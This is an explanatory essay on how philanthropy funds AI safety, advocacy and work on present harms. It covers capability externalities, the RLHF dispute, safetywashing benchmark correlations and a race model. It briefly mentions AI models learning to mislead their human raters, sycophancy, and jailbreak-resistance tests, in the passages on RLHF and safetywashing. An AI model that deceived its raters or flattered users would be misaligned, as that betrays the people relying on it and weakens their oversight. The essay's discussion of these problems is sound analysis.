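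It is less clear that the inspected company would give those engineers enough access. OpenAI has since agreed to assessments by METR and three other groups. But it can withhold information from one of those groups, Apollo Research, to protect its intellectual property, and it can choose which staff Apollo speaks to. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, argues that this arrangement isn't really independent. A company would have even more reason to keep secrets from a competitor. The prize also doesn't oblige anyone to delay a dangerous model after an inspection.

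The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, suggests that donors also pay for prizes to develop verification technology. It wants a consortium of companies and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to run the competitions and test the resulting hardware. If the technology worked, countries that don't trust each other could check whether they were all keeping an agreement.

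### Research or advocacy

Governments already have many proposals for AI rules. A critic who built up the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, argues that even the best of them need advocates to turn them into legislation and persuade politicians to pass it. The critic estimates that American AI governance has three researchers for every advocate and thinks the ratio should be reversed, because a few researchers can supply ideas for many advocates. *ai safety landscape and strategic gaps*, a review of the field, also finds few teams that can turn technical ideas into enforceable standards or communicate with both political parties.

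The critic blames the people who choose the grants. The critic classified individual staff on AI safety grantmaking teams by background and counted about four academic-style thinkers for every political advocate. The academic-style thinkers may find research easier to appreciate, and they may be friends with the researchers. A related census of Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, based on LinkedIn profiles and official biographies, found nobody in AI safety grantmaking who had made grants at a traditional foundation.

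The count is informative but rough. If 25 people split 20 to 5, reclassifying three of the 20 cuts the ratio from four to one to about two to one. Someone's job history also doesn't determine which grants they will favour. The count predates the closure of the Long-Term Future Fund and Coefficient's recent growth.

The critic also complains that the funders assess most AI governance grants without written scoring rubrics. For five years the critic helped run grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 American counties. In those competitions, a rehousing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing the apartments it had promised and up to 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored what could not be counted, and the final scores were public. By contrast, the critic says, the Center for AI Policy's donors never explained how many bills it should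 have influenced or meetings it should have held for $2 million.

The critic sent a draft of these complaints to the five funders a week before publishing them. Several replied with corrections, but the critic says none changed the main point. The funders usually defend informal judgement by saying that nobody can measure whether a grant has made a catastrophe less likely. The critic agrees that such feedback is missing, but thinks this makes it more important to write down what a grant should achieve. Grantmakers could still overrule the score if they explained why.

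A rubric would probably help applicants, who would at least know why they were rejected, but it could also distort their work. If a funder gave points for meetings with Congress, advocates would hold more meetings, including pointless ones. The homelessness programmes could count apartments, which are useful in themselves, but a meeting is useful only if it changes something.

#### Legal limits on lobbying

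American tax law may explain part of the preference for research. An ordinary charity can't support or oppose candidates for office, and lobbying can't be a substantial part of its work. Lobbying means urging legislators to support or reject particular legislation, or urging the public to press them to. Instead of the "substantial part" test, most charities can choose a fixed limit on their lobbying spending: 20% of the first $500,000 of their annual charitable spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, with a cap of $1 million on the total. A charity that spends $2 million a year could therefore spend $250,000 on lobbying, with at most a quarter of that going to appeals to the public.

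Private foundations face tighter rules. They owe tax on grants they earmark for lobbying, though they can give general support to a charity that does some lobbying. They can also pay for non-partisan research that recommends a policy, and for much public education. The law therefore makes research easiest to fund, but foundations can still support advocates.

Donors who want to do more can give to a social-welfare organisation, which can lobby without a spending limit, or to a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Neither gift is tax-deductible. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First, a super PAC that supports AI safety, according to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*.

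Opponents of regulation use super PACs too. One of them, Leading the Future, began in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the super PAC received no new donations in the last quarter before the November 2026 elections, while pro-safety groups became a major source of campaign money.

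### Whether campaigns would backfire

Campaigners could make AI safety a partisan cause, so that one party opposes even modest rules. In the earlier example, a 5% chance of a backlash that cut the probability of success from 30% to 15% would cancel half the campaign's expected benefit. Some people in AI safety also disliked the idea of a mass movement. Campos and Schiff describe the field as elite-led and contrast it with the climate and animal-welfare movements, which treated their causes as social problems from early on.

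So far the public movement has not split neatly by party. In September 2026 the writer Jasmine Sun said on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that many on the left had distrusted safety advocates as part of Silicon Valley, until the Hugging Face attack and anger about data centres brought the two groups together. The conservative broadcaster Tucker Carlson was also giving safety advocates a hearing. In Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the Frontier Act, which would let the government suspend the development or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. But President Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown as a conspiracy, so support from both parties doesn't guarantee a law.

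A popular movement may also win the wrong rules. In July 2026 New York's governor imposed a one-year moratorium on new data centres above 50 megawatts. Developers can still build in other states, and the order doesn't restrict how existing data centres are used. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, warn against broad bans of this kind. They propose that governments decide in advance how much automation of AI research is too dangerous, then encourage companies that pass that point to move resources into safety or into spreading the benefits of existing AI. They are still unsure whether deliberately slowing AI development would do more good than harm, since governments might regulate badly or hold back only the most careful companies and countries.

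Supporters of limits argue that China, the usual example of a competitor that might not slow down, would have trouble catching up. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a leading model but could get only 16,000, and he expected the shortage to last at least three years. American export controls help keep chips scarce, but they have gaps. A White House official said that Moonshot, another Chinese developer, had probably trained its Kimi K3 model on American chips that it smuggled in or used remotely.

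China also has its own reasons for caution. Transformer argues that China will not want to release models that could help criminals attack Chinese computers, and notes that Xi Jinping has spoken about losing control of AI. But a government can keep its best models secret and still develop them as fast as possible.

If China did not also slow down, an American slowdown could safely last only about as long as the American lead. Donors who want a pause of several years would need an agreement between the two governments and a way for each to check that the other is complying. Export controls may make that agreement harder to reach, because China would be promising to slow down while the United States was already holding it back.

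## The case for funding work on present harms and public accountability

Other funders and scholars think the AI systems already in use should come first. Employers use AI to screen job applicants, lenders to assess borrowers, and police to recognise faces. People treated unfairly by one of these systems may never learn why, and probably had no say in whether to use it. Donors who take this view fund work on discrimination, surveillance and labour, and on ways to hold companies and governments accountable for the systems they choose.

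Present harms are easier to measure than a catastrophe that has never happened. Suppose a bank's software wrongly turns down 2,000 creditworthy applicants a year from one ethnic group, and a $200,000 audit leads the bank to correct half the mistakes. The audit costs $200 for each extra loan in its first year, and the funder can check the bank's later decisions to see whether the correction lasted. This result is much clearer than anything a safety funder can show, although a tiny reduction in the chance of a catastrophe might still be worth more.

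The case is also about who holds power. MacArthur Foundation's *Technology in the Public Interest* argues that AI companies answer to investors rather than the public, and so tend to put profit first. It adds that a race for dominance among a few companies and governments is weakening efforts to keep AI accurate, safe and respectful of human rights. Campaigners for limits on AGI object to the same race, but they mainly want to prevent a future system from being built too soon, while MacArthur mainly wants more public control over systems that organisations are already adopting.

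In a Pew Research Center survey, 55% of American adults said they wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. This supports the demand for accountability, but it doesn't show which harms a donor should tackle first.

### The Humanity AI coalition

In October 2025 ten American foundations launched Humanity AI and promised $500 million over five years. They include Ford, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla, Packard and the Omidyar Network. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists five subjects: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. Security here includes driverless cars and automated credit decisions, so it is much broader than protecting AI models from theft.

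The coalition's members make some grants on their own, with advice from the group, and others from a pooled fund, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Big Philanthropy teams up to take on Big AI*. The coalition describes the $500 million as new investment, but outsiders can't easily check this because a foundation that already funded work on AI might have made some of the same grants without joining.

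Humanity AI announced its first pooled grants on 12 May 2026 (Mellon Foundation, *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, 2026). Only $8 million of the $18 million was for named recipients. The Ford Foundation's version of the announcement lists ten organisations receiving $500,000 each, including the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, and the Pulitzer Center, which trains and supports journalists who report on AI. Another $3 million goes to AI Civics, led by the research institute Data & Society. The programme will begin with discussions in public libraries about how participants' communities should use AI. The announcement praises the recipients' records but doesn't explain how the coalition chose them.

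The remaining $10 million is for an open call, which Humanity AI (2026) announced in September. The funder particularly wants applicants who haven't thought of themselves as having a role in shaping AI. Under its *Open Call for Proposals*, the people most affected by a technology must set a project's goals and drive the work. For example, a group of teachers might hold an assembly to write AI guidelines for schools, or workers might organise against AI surveillance by their employer. Grants range from $75,000 to $1 million and can last up to three years.

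The call excludes projects that mainly teach people to use AI, and projects that are mainly research and don't help communities lead or act. Safety funders, by contrast, face complaints that they favour research over advocacy. The call covers three of the coalition's five subjects, leaving out democracy and security. Applications closed on 21 October 2026, and Humanity AI had not announced any winners by late 2026.

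MacArthur has separately announced $10 million of its own grants in support of the coalition. The foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* lists eight recipients, including AI Now, the Brookings Institution and the London School of Economics, which receive $2 million each. Together with the pooled grants, these grants total $18 million, less than 4% of the sum promised, about a year into a five-year programme. The real total is probably higher because the other nine members also make grants, but the coalition doesn't appear to have published a combined figure. Some of the announced money may also not have reached the recipients yet.

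In December 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, which is tied to the AI developer, awarded $40.5 million to 208 community groups, an average of about $195,000 each, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. The grants are unrestricted, so recipients could spend them on scrutinising OpenAI, but a group that hopes for a second grant may be reluctant to do so.

### Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar

The Ford Foundation was funding work on technology and civil rights long before Humanity AI existed. Its *U.S. and International Strategy* describes support for policy research, lawsuits and campaigns against surveillance and algorithmic bias. The foundation also helps public bodies and charities employ technologists, because lawyers and policy experts often can't tell how a system works. The strategy lists an annual budget of $14 million and 118 recipients, though those figures seem to be several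 years old.

Ford can point to changes that people outside the field would recognise. It supports a group of civil-rights advocates and technologists who in 2014 published principles on the use of large datasets. Ford says their collaboration led to Google's ban on advertisements for predatory payday loans, and to city and state bans on facial recognition. Other campaigners worked on the same issues, so Ford's share of the credit is uncertain.

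MacArthur concentrates on evaluating and auditing AI. It funds research on methods, work on laws that would require them, and networks of people who use AI in fields such as healthcare. It prefers to give grants that organisations can spend as they like, and it doesn't accept unsolicited proposals. In early 2026 it was still working out its strategy for a second programme, on jobs and young people in Chicago, according to MacArthur Foundation's *AI Opportunity*. That programme wasn't taking unsolicited proposals either. MacArthur therefore promotes public control of AI while its own staff and board decide what to fund. Humanity AI's open call partly answers this objection, since anyone eligible can apply.

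Omidyar commissioned focus groups on the public's priorities before it committed $30 million to generative AI in December 2023. The groups concluded that racial bias, deepfakes and intellectual property protection should come before existential risk, the danger of human extinction or a comparable disaster. Axios' *Philanthropists offer $30M for more inclusive AI* (2023) reports that Omidyar adopted the same order. Focus groups are a sensible way to find out how AI affects people's lives, though they are poor at estimating the chance of an event nobody has experienced.

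Omidyar Network (2023) funded the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, America's largest federation of trade unions, to bring workers' experiences of AI to legislators. It funded two other organisations to draw up proposals for publicly owned alternatives to commercial AI. It also planned to put money into venture capital funds for companies using AI in areas such as medical diagnosis, so its programme did not oppose the industry as a whole.

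### Scholars who criticise funding for extinction risk

Some scholars think funders of work on extinction risk have misunderstood the problem or helped cause it. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the philosopher Émile P. Torres trace the pursuit of AGI to a set of ideas they call TESCREAL, short for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to enhance people with technology, effective altruists try to do the most good with limited resources, and longtermists give great weight to future generations.

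In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres argue that these ideas grew out of the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They say that racism, ableism and other attitudes from that movement persist among people building AGI. They also argue that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders avoid accountability. Their evidence is mostly historical and covers who held these ideas, what they wrote, and how they were connected. For instance, Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" and led the British Eugenics Society.

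This history may help explain why some people want AGI, but it can't show whether AGI would be dangerous. The fear of losing control of machines also has other origins. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* recounts how the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people. The terms "effective altruism" and "longtermism" came into use decades later.

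Gebru and Torres also argue, independently of the history, that researchers should build systems for defined tasks, because engineers can then develop suitable safety procedures. If a system only translates medical leaflets, testers can check its translations against those of professionals. Nobody could write a complete set of tests for a machine meant to do everything. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute holds a similar view, though he puts much more weight on the danger of losing control.

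A different criticism concerns how ideas about extinction risk spread. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe AI safety as an epistemic community, a group whose members share moral convictions and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. They examine careers advice, online forums, forecasts, research papers, and prize competitions. A student might find the field on a forum, follow its careers advice, enter a prize competition whose judges share its assumptions, and produce forecasts that the next student reads. Each stage can make the shared beliefs look better supported, even if nobody outside the community has tested them.

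This is good evidence of how the field recruits people and passes on ideas, but it doesn't show that the ideas are wrong. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to study in depth the communities concerned with present harms, so a funder can't learn from their work whether those communities are more open to dissent. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that safety researchers escaped some of academia's problems by working largely outside universities, but may also have lost some of its strengths.

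In their 2023 *Science* editorial *AI Safety on Whose Terms?*, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson object to treating safety as a technical problem for specialists. They argue that the dangers of AI depend on the people and institutions using it, and that no group of experts should decide alone which risks count or whose values AI should follow. They note that technology companies were advertising their investment in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. An editorial is too short to prove that one caused the other, and those companies were also cutting other jobs at the time.

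Lazar and Nelson's question matters even to someone who mainly fears extinction. If researchers found a way to make an AI obey its owner perfectly, the owner could still use it to spy on workers or crush political opponents. Solving alignment would not settle who gives the orders, and a safety funder who ignored this might help the wrong person.

### The safety funders' reply

Coefficient Giving and similar funders mainly defend their choice by pointing to the scale of the danger and the lack of other funding. The argument about scale doesn't require valuing distant generations above people alive now. Coefficient also allocated $1 billion in 2026 to GiveWell's recommendations, which are for highly cost-effective charities, mostly in global health. That allocation is hard to reconcile with the charge that the largest AI safety funder neglects present suffering, though it doesn't address the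 complaint about harm from AI.

The argument that present harms already attract enough money from other sources has become weaker. The Humanity AI coalition's pledge averages $100 million a year, less than a tenth of what Coefficient alone expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Foundations outside the coalition also fund work on present harms, and courts and regulators already enforce laws against discrimination, but philanthropic money for preventing AI catastrophes is no longer obviously scarcer than money for work on present harms and accountability.

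Safety funders have also tried to hear from people who disagree with them, through Open Philanthropy's essay contest and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's freedom and fairness tracks. Critics such as Lazar and Nelson could fairly answer that the funders still choose the questions and the evaluators. So do most foundations, including those that fund work on present harms.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a definition that both sides could use, on which AI safety research is any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. A funder who accepted this would have to judge a project on bias by the harm it could prevent, instead of dismissing it as belonging to another field. But that funder could still compare the projects and spend most of the money on preventing catastrophes.

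### Whether one concern displaces the other

In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about extinction distract people from the harms AI is already causing, as critics often say. *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025) reports the results. Some participants read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants remained more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe throughout.

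This is the best direct evidence against displacement, but it comes only from members of the public who had just read a few headlines. Parliaments have limited time for debate, so they can't take up two issues at once as easily as a person can worry about both.

There is little sign in the funding record that AI safety and work on present harms have taken money from each other. Most of Humanity AI's founders were never important safety funders, and Good Ventures might have spent more on global health if it hadn't funded AI safety. Funding for both causes has grown since ChatGPT appeared. In November 2023, a month before Omidyar announced its $30 million, ten foundations pledged more than $200 million for AI in the public interest. Warnings about extinction may even have helped raise money for work on present harms, by making AI a subject general-purpose foundations could no longer ignore,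 though nobody knows how much that work would have received without the warnings.

Governments provide a better example of displacement. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute has a limited number of testers, so concentrating on the most serious risks leaves fewer for everything else. But ministers emphasised national security and crime, so it would be unfair to blame the change entirely on people worried about extinction.

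AI safety and AI ethics researchers also mostly write papers with colleagues from their own field. One more safety researcher therefore doesn't necessarily mean one fewer ethics researcher, but each group may miss methods the other has already worked out.

### Audits and other common ground

Independent audits are the clearest example of work that both groups support. MacArthur funds audit methods, and Humanity AI's open call accepts proposals for them. Omidyar backed Humane Intelligence, an organisation that runs red-teaming exercises, in which people try to make an AI system misbehave. On the safety side, Coefficient's grants for tests of dangerous abilities and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's inspection prize serve a similar purpose.

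Auditors who study present harms need many of the same things as auditors who study catastrophic risks. Testing whether a model gives worse medical advice to women requires access to the model, and so does testing whether it could help design a virus. Both groups also need enough independence to publish results the developer dislikes. A law that guaranteed access and protected auditors from retaliation would help both, so their funders could share the cost of campaigning for it.

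Safety funders and funders focused on present harms would still disagree about which systems to audit. Safety funders worry most about the largest models, and may want them inspected before release. But a program that ranks job applicants can discriminate against thousands of people even though it is far too weak to cause a catastrophe. A law covering only models trained with enormous amounts of computing would miss that program. If the law instead covered only AI used in hiring, lending and healthcare, it would not apply to a dangerous model inside a laboratory.

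Some organisations already work on both sides of the divide. The Packard Foundation helped found Humanity AI and also funds the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Aguirre co-founded the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which brings together more than 50 organisations seeking AI that is "safe, democratized, and fair". It plans to coordinate policy across American states and create demand for better AI products. Both sides also worry about concentrated corporate power. Omidyar has funded AI Now to study it, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's fairness evaluators look at AI monopolies.

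Cooperation is harder on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Humanity AI prioritizes projects that use open-weight or open-source models because it wants communities to control their own technology instead of depending on a company. Many safety researchers worry that users can remove such a model's safeguards, and that its developer can't recall it after discovering a dangerous ability. The disagreement matters little for a small model that helps a library catalogue its books, but the freedom to copy and change a model would be much riskier if it could design a virus.

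## Whether safety funding also speeds up AGI

A safety grant can backfire if it also helps companies build AGI sooner, for instance by making AI a better product whose revenue pays for larger models. People in the field call this unintended speed-up a capability externality.

The worry starts from an idea in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom doubted that governments could fully enforce a ban on a technology with large commercial potential. But he thought people could affect the order in which technologies arrive, and should try to delay dangerous ones and speed up protective ones. With engineered diseases, that would mean having vaccines, drugs and sensors before anyone has the weapons. He called this differential technological development, and offered it as an alternative to slowing down all technology. The EA Forum's *Differential progress* uses its title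 as a broader term for speeding up any progress that lowers risk and delaying any that raises it.

It is often hard to tell which technologies are protective. Nielsen (2024) points out in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* that Bostrom's 2002 list of protective technologies included superintelligence. Bostrom knew superintelligence was dangerous too, but thought that getting it early would help people defend themselves against self-replicating nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects few people would classify it as protective now, and wonders how much such classifications just reflect whichever danger people are discussing at the time. He gives other hard cases, such as the missile shield Ronald Reagan proposed for the United States. It would have stopped incoming missiles, but it might also have weakened the threat of retaliation and so tempted America to strike first.

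Nielsen worries that funders already base grants on the distinction between safety and capability research, and he wants independent evaluators to keep rechecking it. He wrote this while at Astera, which now funds AGI research that its founder expects to be safer. A funder who can't neatly separate the two kinds of research has to ask how much a grant will contribute to each.

### A break-even calculation

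A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how large a speed-up would cancel the benefit of a grant. Suppose that all that matters is the total amount of safety work people do before AGI arrives. A grant adds some work. If it also brings AGI forward, everyone else in the field loses that much time. The grant therefore helps if:

work added by the grant > the field's yearly work × years by which AGI comes sooner

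Suppose a grant buys 20 researcher-years of safety research in a field that does 1,000 a year. If the grant also brings AGI forward by about seven days (0.02 years), the field loses as much research as it gains. With a speed-up of three days, it loses about 8 researcher-years and gains 20. With a speed-up of two weeks, it loses about 38, so the grant does more harm than good.

If a grant brings AGI forward by a week, the field loses the last week before AGI, so the calculation should use the size of the field at that time. If the field has quadrupled by then, the same grant breaks even at a speed-up of less than two days. Resolution and others hope that AI systems will soon do much of the research. If these systems were doing the equivalent of 100,000 researcher-years a year just before AGI, a speed-up of two hours would outweigh the research the grant funded. Bowkis and colleagues doubt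 the quality of automated research, which is a reason to give the lost automated work less weight.

If there was a 60% chance that another funder would have paid for the same project, the grant adds only 8 researcher-years on average, but it also causes only 40% of the speed-up. The break-even point is still seven days, but the decision matters less.

A grant's safety benefit and its speedup of AGI can shrink by different amounts once the funder subtracts what would have happened anyway. Suppose a project seems to bring AGI forward by ten days, which would lose the field 27 researcher-years and make the grant harmful. If companies would have found the profitable part themselves with a delay of only two days, the grant loses the field just 5 or 6 researcher-years and is worth making. An odd idea that no company would have tried is riskier, because if it proves profitable, the funder can't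 discount the speedup in this way.

The model treats every researcher-year as equal, but some research has to happen in sequence. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* similarly argues that technological progress in general depends on how well people can divide up work and combine the results, as well as on the amount of labour. If a theory of alignment needs ten years of ideas that each build on the last, hiring more people in year nine won't help much, and losing the final two months could mean not having the theory at all. A funder who thinks alignment is like this should be much stricter about speeding up AGI than the model implies.

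There is also a case for being less strict. Researchers may learn most from systems that are close to being dangerous, in which case work done years earlier is worth less than work done near the end. Time gained by holding back now may also be lost later if developers catch up in a rush. And the model leaves out the lives that an earlier AGI might save.

### The dispute over human feedback

The best-documented argument about a real case concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, developers train a second model to predict those ratings, and then they train the first model to give answers with high predicted ratings.

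Paul Christiano began writing about this approach in 2015 and worked on it at OpenAI from 2017, the year of Open Philanthropy's grant. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving started a larger team there to apply it to language models. Christiano took over the team when Irving left for DeepMind. By the time Christiano left at the start of 2021, the team had refined the method until it seemed ready for commercial use. OpenAI later used it in ChatGPT.

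Christiano (2023) defends RLHF research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He says that before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought training an AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in what would go wrong if it succeeded. Once it worked, researchers could study how a model might learn to mislead the people rating it. They could also attempt harder methods such as debate, which need the same technical ingredients. He thinks each project should address an important failure, and doesn't claim that all RLHF research helps with alignment.

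Christiano also thinks the speed-up was small, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well as RLHF, and companies were increasingly likely to adopt RLHF without help from safety researchers. He guesses, wildly by his own account, that his work at OpenAI brought powerful AI forward by a few days and put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, though not the top 10.

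In the break-even model, even a few days may be a significant loss. Over four days, a field of 1,000 researchers would lose about 11 researcher-years, and a field of 10,000 would lose about 110. A small team working for four years could make up 11 researcher-years, but probably not 110. Christiano's main claim for RLHF is that it made later safety research more productive. If it did, his defence is stronger than these figures suggest, because a count of researcher-years leaves out productivity.

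Oliver Habryka, one of the designers of the S-process, thought the harm was far greater. In the discussion of Christiano's post, he called RLHF almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, by raising OpenAI's value and starting a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano replied that ChatGPT had succeeded because it was easy to use, OpenAI had trained it to hold a conversation, and the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He expected people to notice by the time GPT-4 was released anyway.

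The two then found that they disagreed less than they had thought. Habryka estimated total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano said he could probably accept that. He guessed that such an increase would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. He thought ChatGPT's release had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka still considered the $10 billion three to five times as harmful as ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards AGI.

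These figures are guesses, but they give a rough sense of scale for an ordinary grant. If $10 billion brings AGI forward by one or two weeks, each week of acceleration costs investors between $5 billion and $10 billion. A grant for 20 researcher-years might cost $5 million and would break even if it brought AGI forward by seven days. To do that, it would have to accelerate AI at least a thousand times as efficiently as ordinary investment does. If AI systems were doing 100,000 researcher-years of safety work a year, ten or twenty times would be enough to reach the break-even point. Most grants probably fall well short of a thousand, so funders have more reason to watch for the rare project that removes an obstacle to selling AI than to worry equally about every grant.

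Whether RLHF removed such an obstacle is still unclear. OpenAI had trained one version of GPT-3.5 mainly on examples of good answers and the next with RLHF, and Christiano had seen comparisons suggesting a real but modest improvement. Others pointed out that OpenAI might also have changed the data between versions. A critic countered with Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which the critic considered too badly behaved to sell. The critic believed that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, but this was an outsider's guess.

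They also disagreed about who else would have done the work. Christiano doubted that nobody else would have tried RLHF. He said that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have done it or something just as good. One critic replied that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have stayed away if someone had convinced him that RLHF would help sell AI. Another said that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had added nothing to safety either. Christiano answered that nearly all research matters because it makes something happen sooner, and that this applies to its benefits as much as its harms.

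He is right that replacement doesn't settle the question, since it reduces both the benefit and the harm. But the case does show that people working on safety developed a method that companies then wanted for commercial reasons. Estimates of how much time was lost as a result range from days to weeks, and nobody has a good way to narrow them.

### Lightcone's offices

Habryka gave up a large project partly because of this worry. His organisation, Lightcone, had opened offices in Berkeley, California, in August 2021 for people working on AI safety and related causes. Rent, food and contractors cost about $110,000 a month, and between 500 and 600 people used the offices at some point. Habryka and Pace (2023) explain in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* why they decided to close the offices that March.

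Habryka thought that people concerned about AGI had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. In his experience, hearing about the dangers had mostly made people more excited about AGI and more eager to build it first. He also found much alignment research suspiciously hard to distinguish from capability research, and suspected that researchers gained status by presenting the same work as both. If he was right, providing cheap office space for the whole field would support work that speeds up AGI as well as work that makes it safer.

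Habryka and Pace had other reasons too. The collapse of FTX had badly damaged Habryka's trust in the surrounding community. Pace thought the offices took too much of the staff's attention, and was disappointed by how little the people using them invested in one another. Habryka also wondered whether some of his gloom came from seeing his social circle become more professional. Their decision is therefore weak evidence about how much field-building speeds up AGI, but it shows that the concern can change what an experienced organiser is willing to support.

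### Safety tests that reward capability

Habryka's suspicion about alignment research is partly testable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether the models that do best on safety tests are simply the most capable ones. For each of 26 chat models, they combined the results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score. They weighted the tests so that the score captured as much of the variation between models as possible, which was about 71%.

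They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. On every safety test, a higher score means safer behaviour. The table gives some of the results.

| What a high score means | Test | Correlation with capability |
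|---|---|---|
| Answers hard questions about long texts | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Recognises everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Gives answers that people tend to prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resists people's tricks for getting harmful answers | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
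| Avoids harmful conduct in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP, biosecurity | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues call a correlation with capability below 40% low. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety test with a correlation of 80% is hardly distinguishable from another capability test. About half of the safety tests had this problem. QuALITY is listed as a safety test because researchers use it in experiments on supervising AI more capable than they are.

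Sometimes a safety score tracks accuracy because of how the test calculates it. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. Suppose one model is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time, while another is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first gets 0.24 and the second 0.09 on the Brier score, a common measure of error in which lower is better, because it also rewards accuracy. Ren and colleagues found that language models' Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with only 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

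Because many safety scores correlate highly with capability, a company can improve them just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such a capability gain as a safety advance, and they warn that researchers have an incentive to do this in grant applications. But a correlation across models doesn't show that the research itself makes AI more capable. For example, a team might reduce a model's misconceptions without improving its reasoning, even though more capable models also have fewer misconceptions.

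The results are most useful to funders as a guide to which problems companies will fix without charity. If a problem shrinks as models improve, a donor can usually leave it to the companies. Among the models tested, the more capable ones flattered users more and knew more about weapons, so work on those problems is less likely to be redundant. The pattern may have changed since, because the models date from 2024 or earlier and developers have new training methods. A low correlation with capability also doesn't guarantee that a test measures anything important.

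A grantmaker could ask applicants to try a new method on one fixed model and report the model's capability score before and after. If the model gets better at resisting harmful requests and its capability score doesn't change, the grant has probably paid for safety. Ren and colleagues are doubtful about relying on such norms, because researchers have drifted away from them before when improving the whole model was an easier way to raise a popular score. They would prefer tests on which greater capability can't raise the score.

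### What rival developers learn about each other

Coefficient's grants for tests and for Epoch AI's data could speed up AGI in a different way, by showing developers how close their rivals are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to study how such knowledge affects safety.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between zero and some maximum, and each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins, so a team can improve its chance of winning by taking less care. The probability that the winner's AI works properly equals the team's safety level. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster, so a safety level of 0.8 leaves a 20% chance of disaster.

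How much a team cuts corners on safety depends partly on how much it minds losing, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 is as happy for a rival to succeed as to succeed itself, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Corner-cutting also depends on the maximum capability teams can have. If that is high, skill mostly decides the race, and cutting corners gains a team little.

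Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team picks the safety level that suits it best, given how the others behave. They compare three levels of knowledge, writing *n* for the number of teams, *e* for enmity and *m* for the maximum capability:

- If no team knows any capability, even its own, each chooses a safety level of *m*/(*en*).
- If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1). Weak teams take the most risks, because they are unlikely to win otherwise.
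- If every team knows every capability, the leader chooses its lead over the second team divided by *e*.

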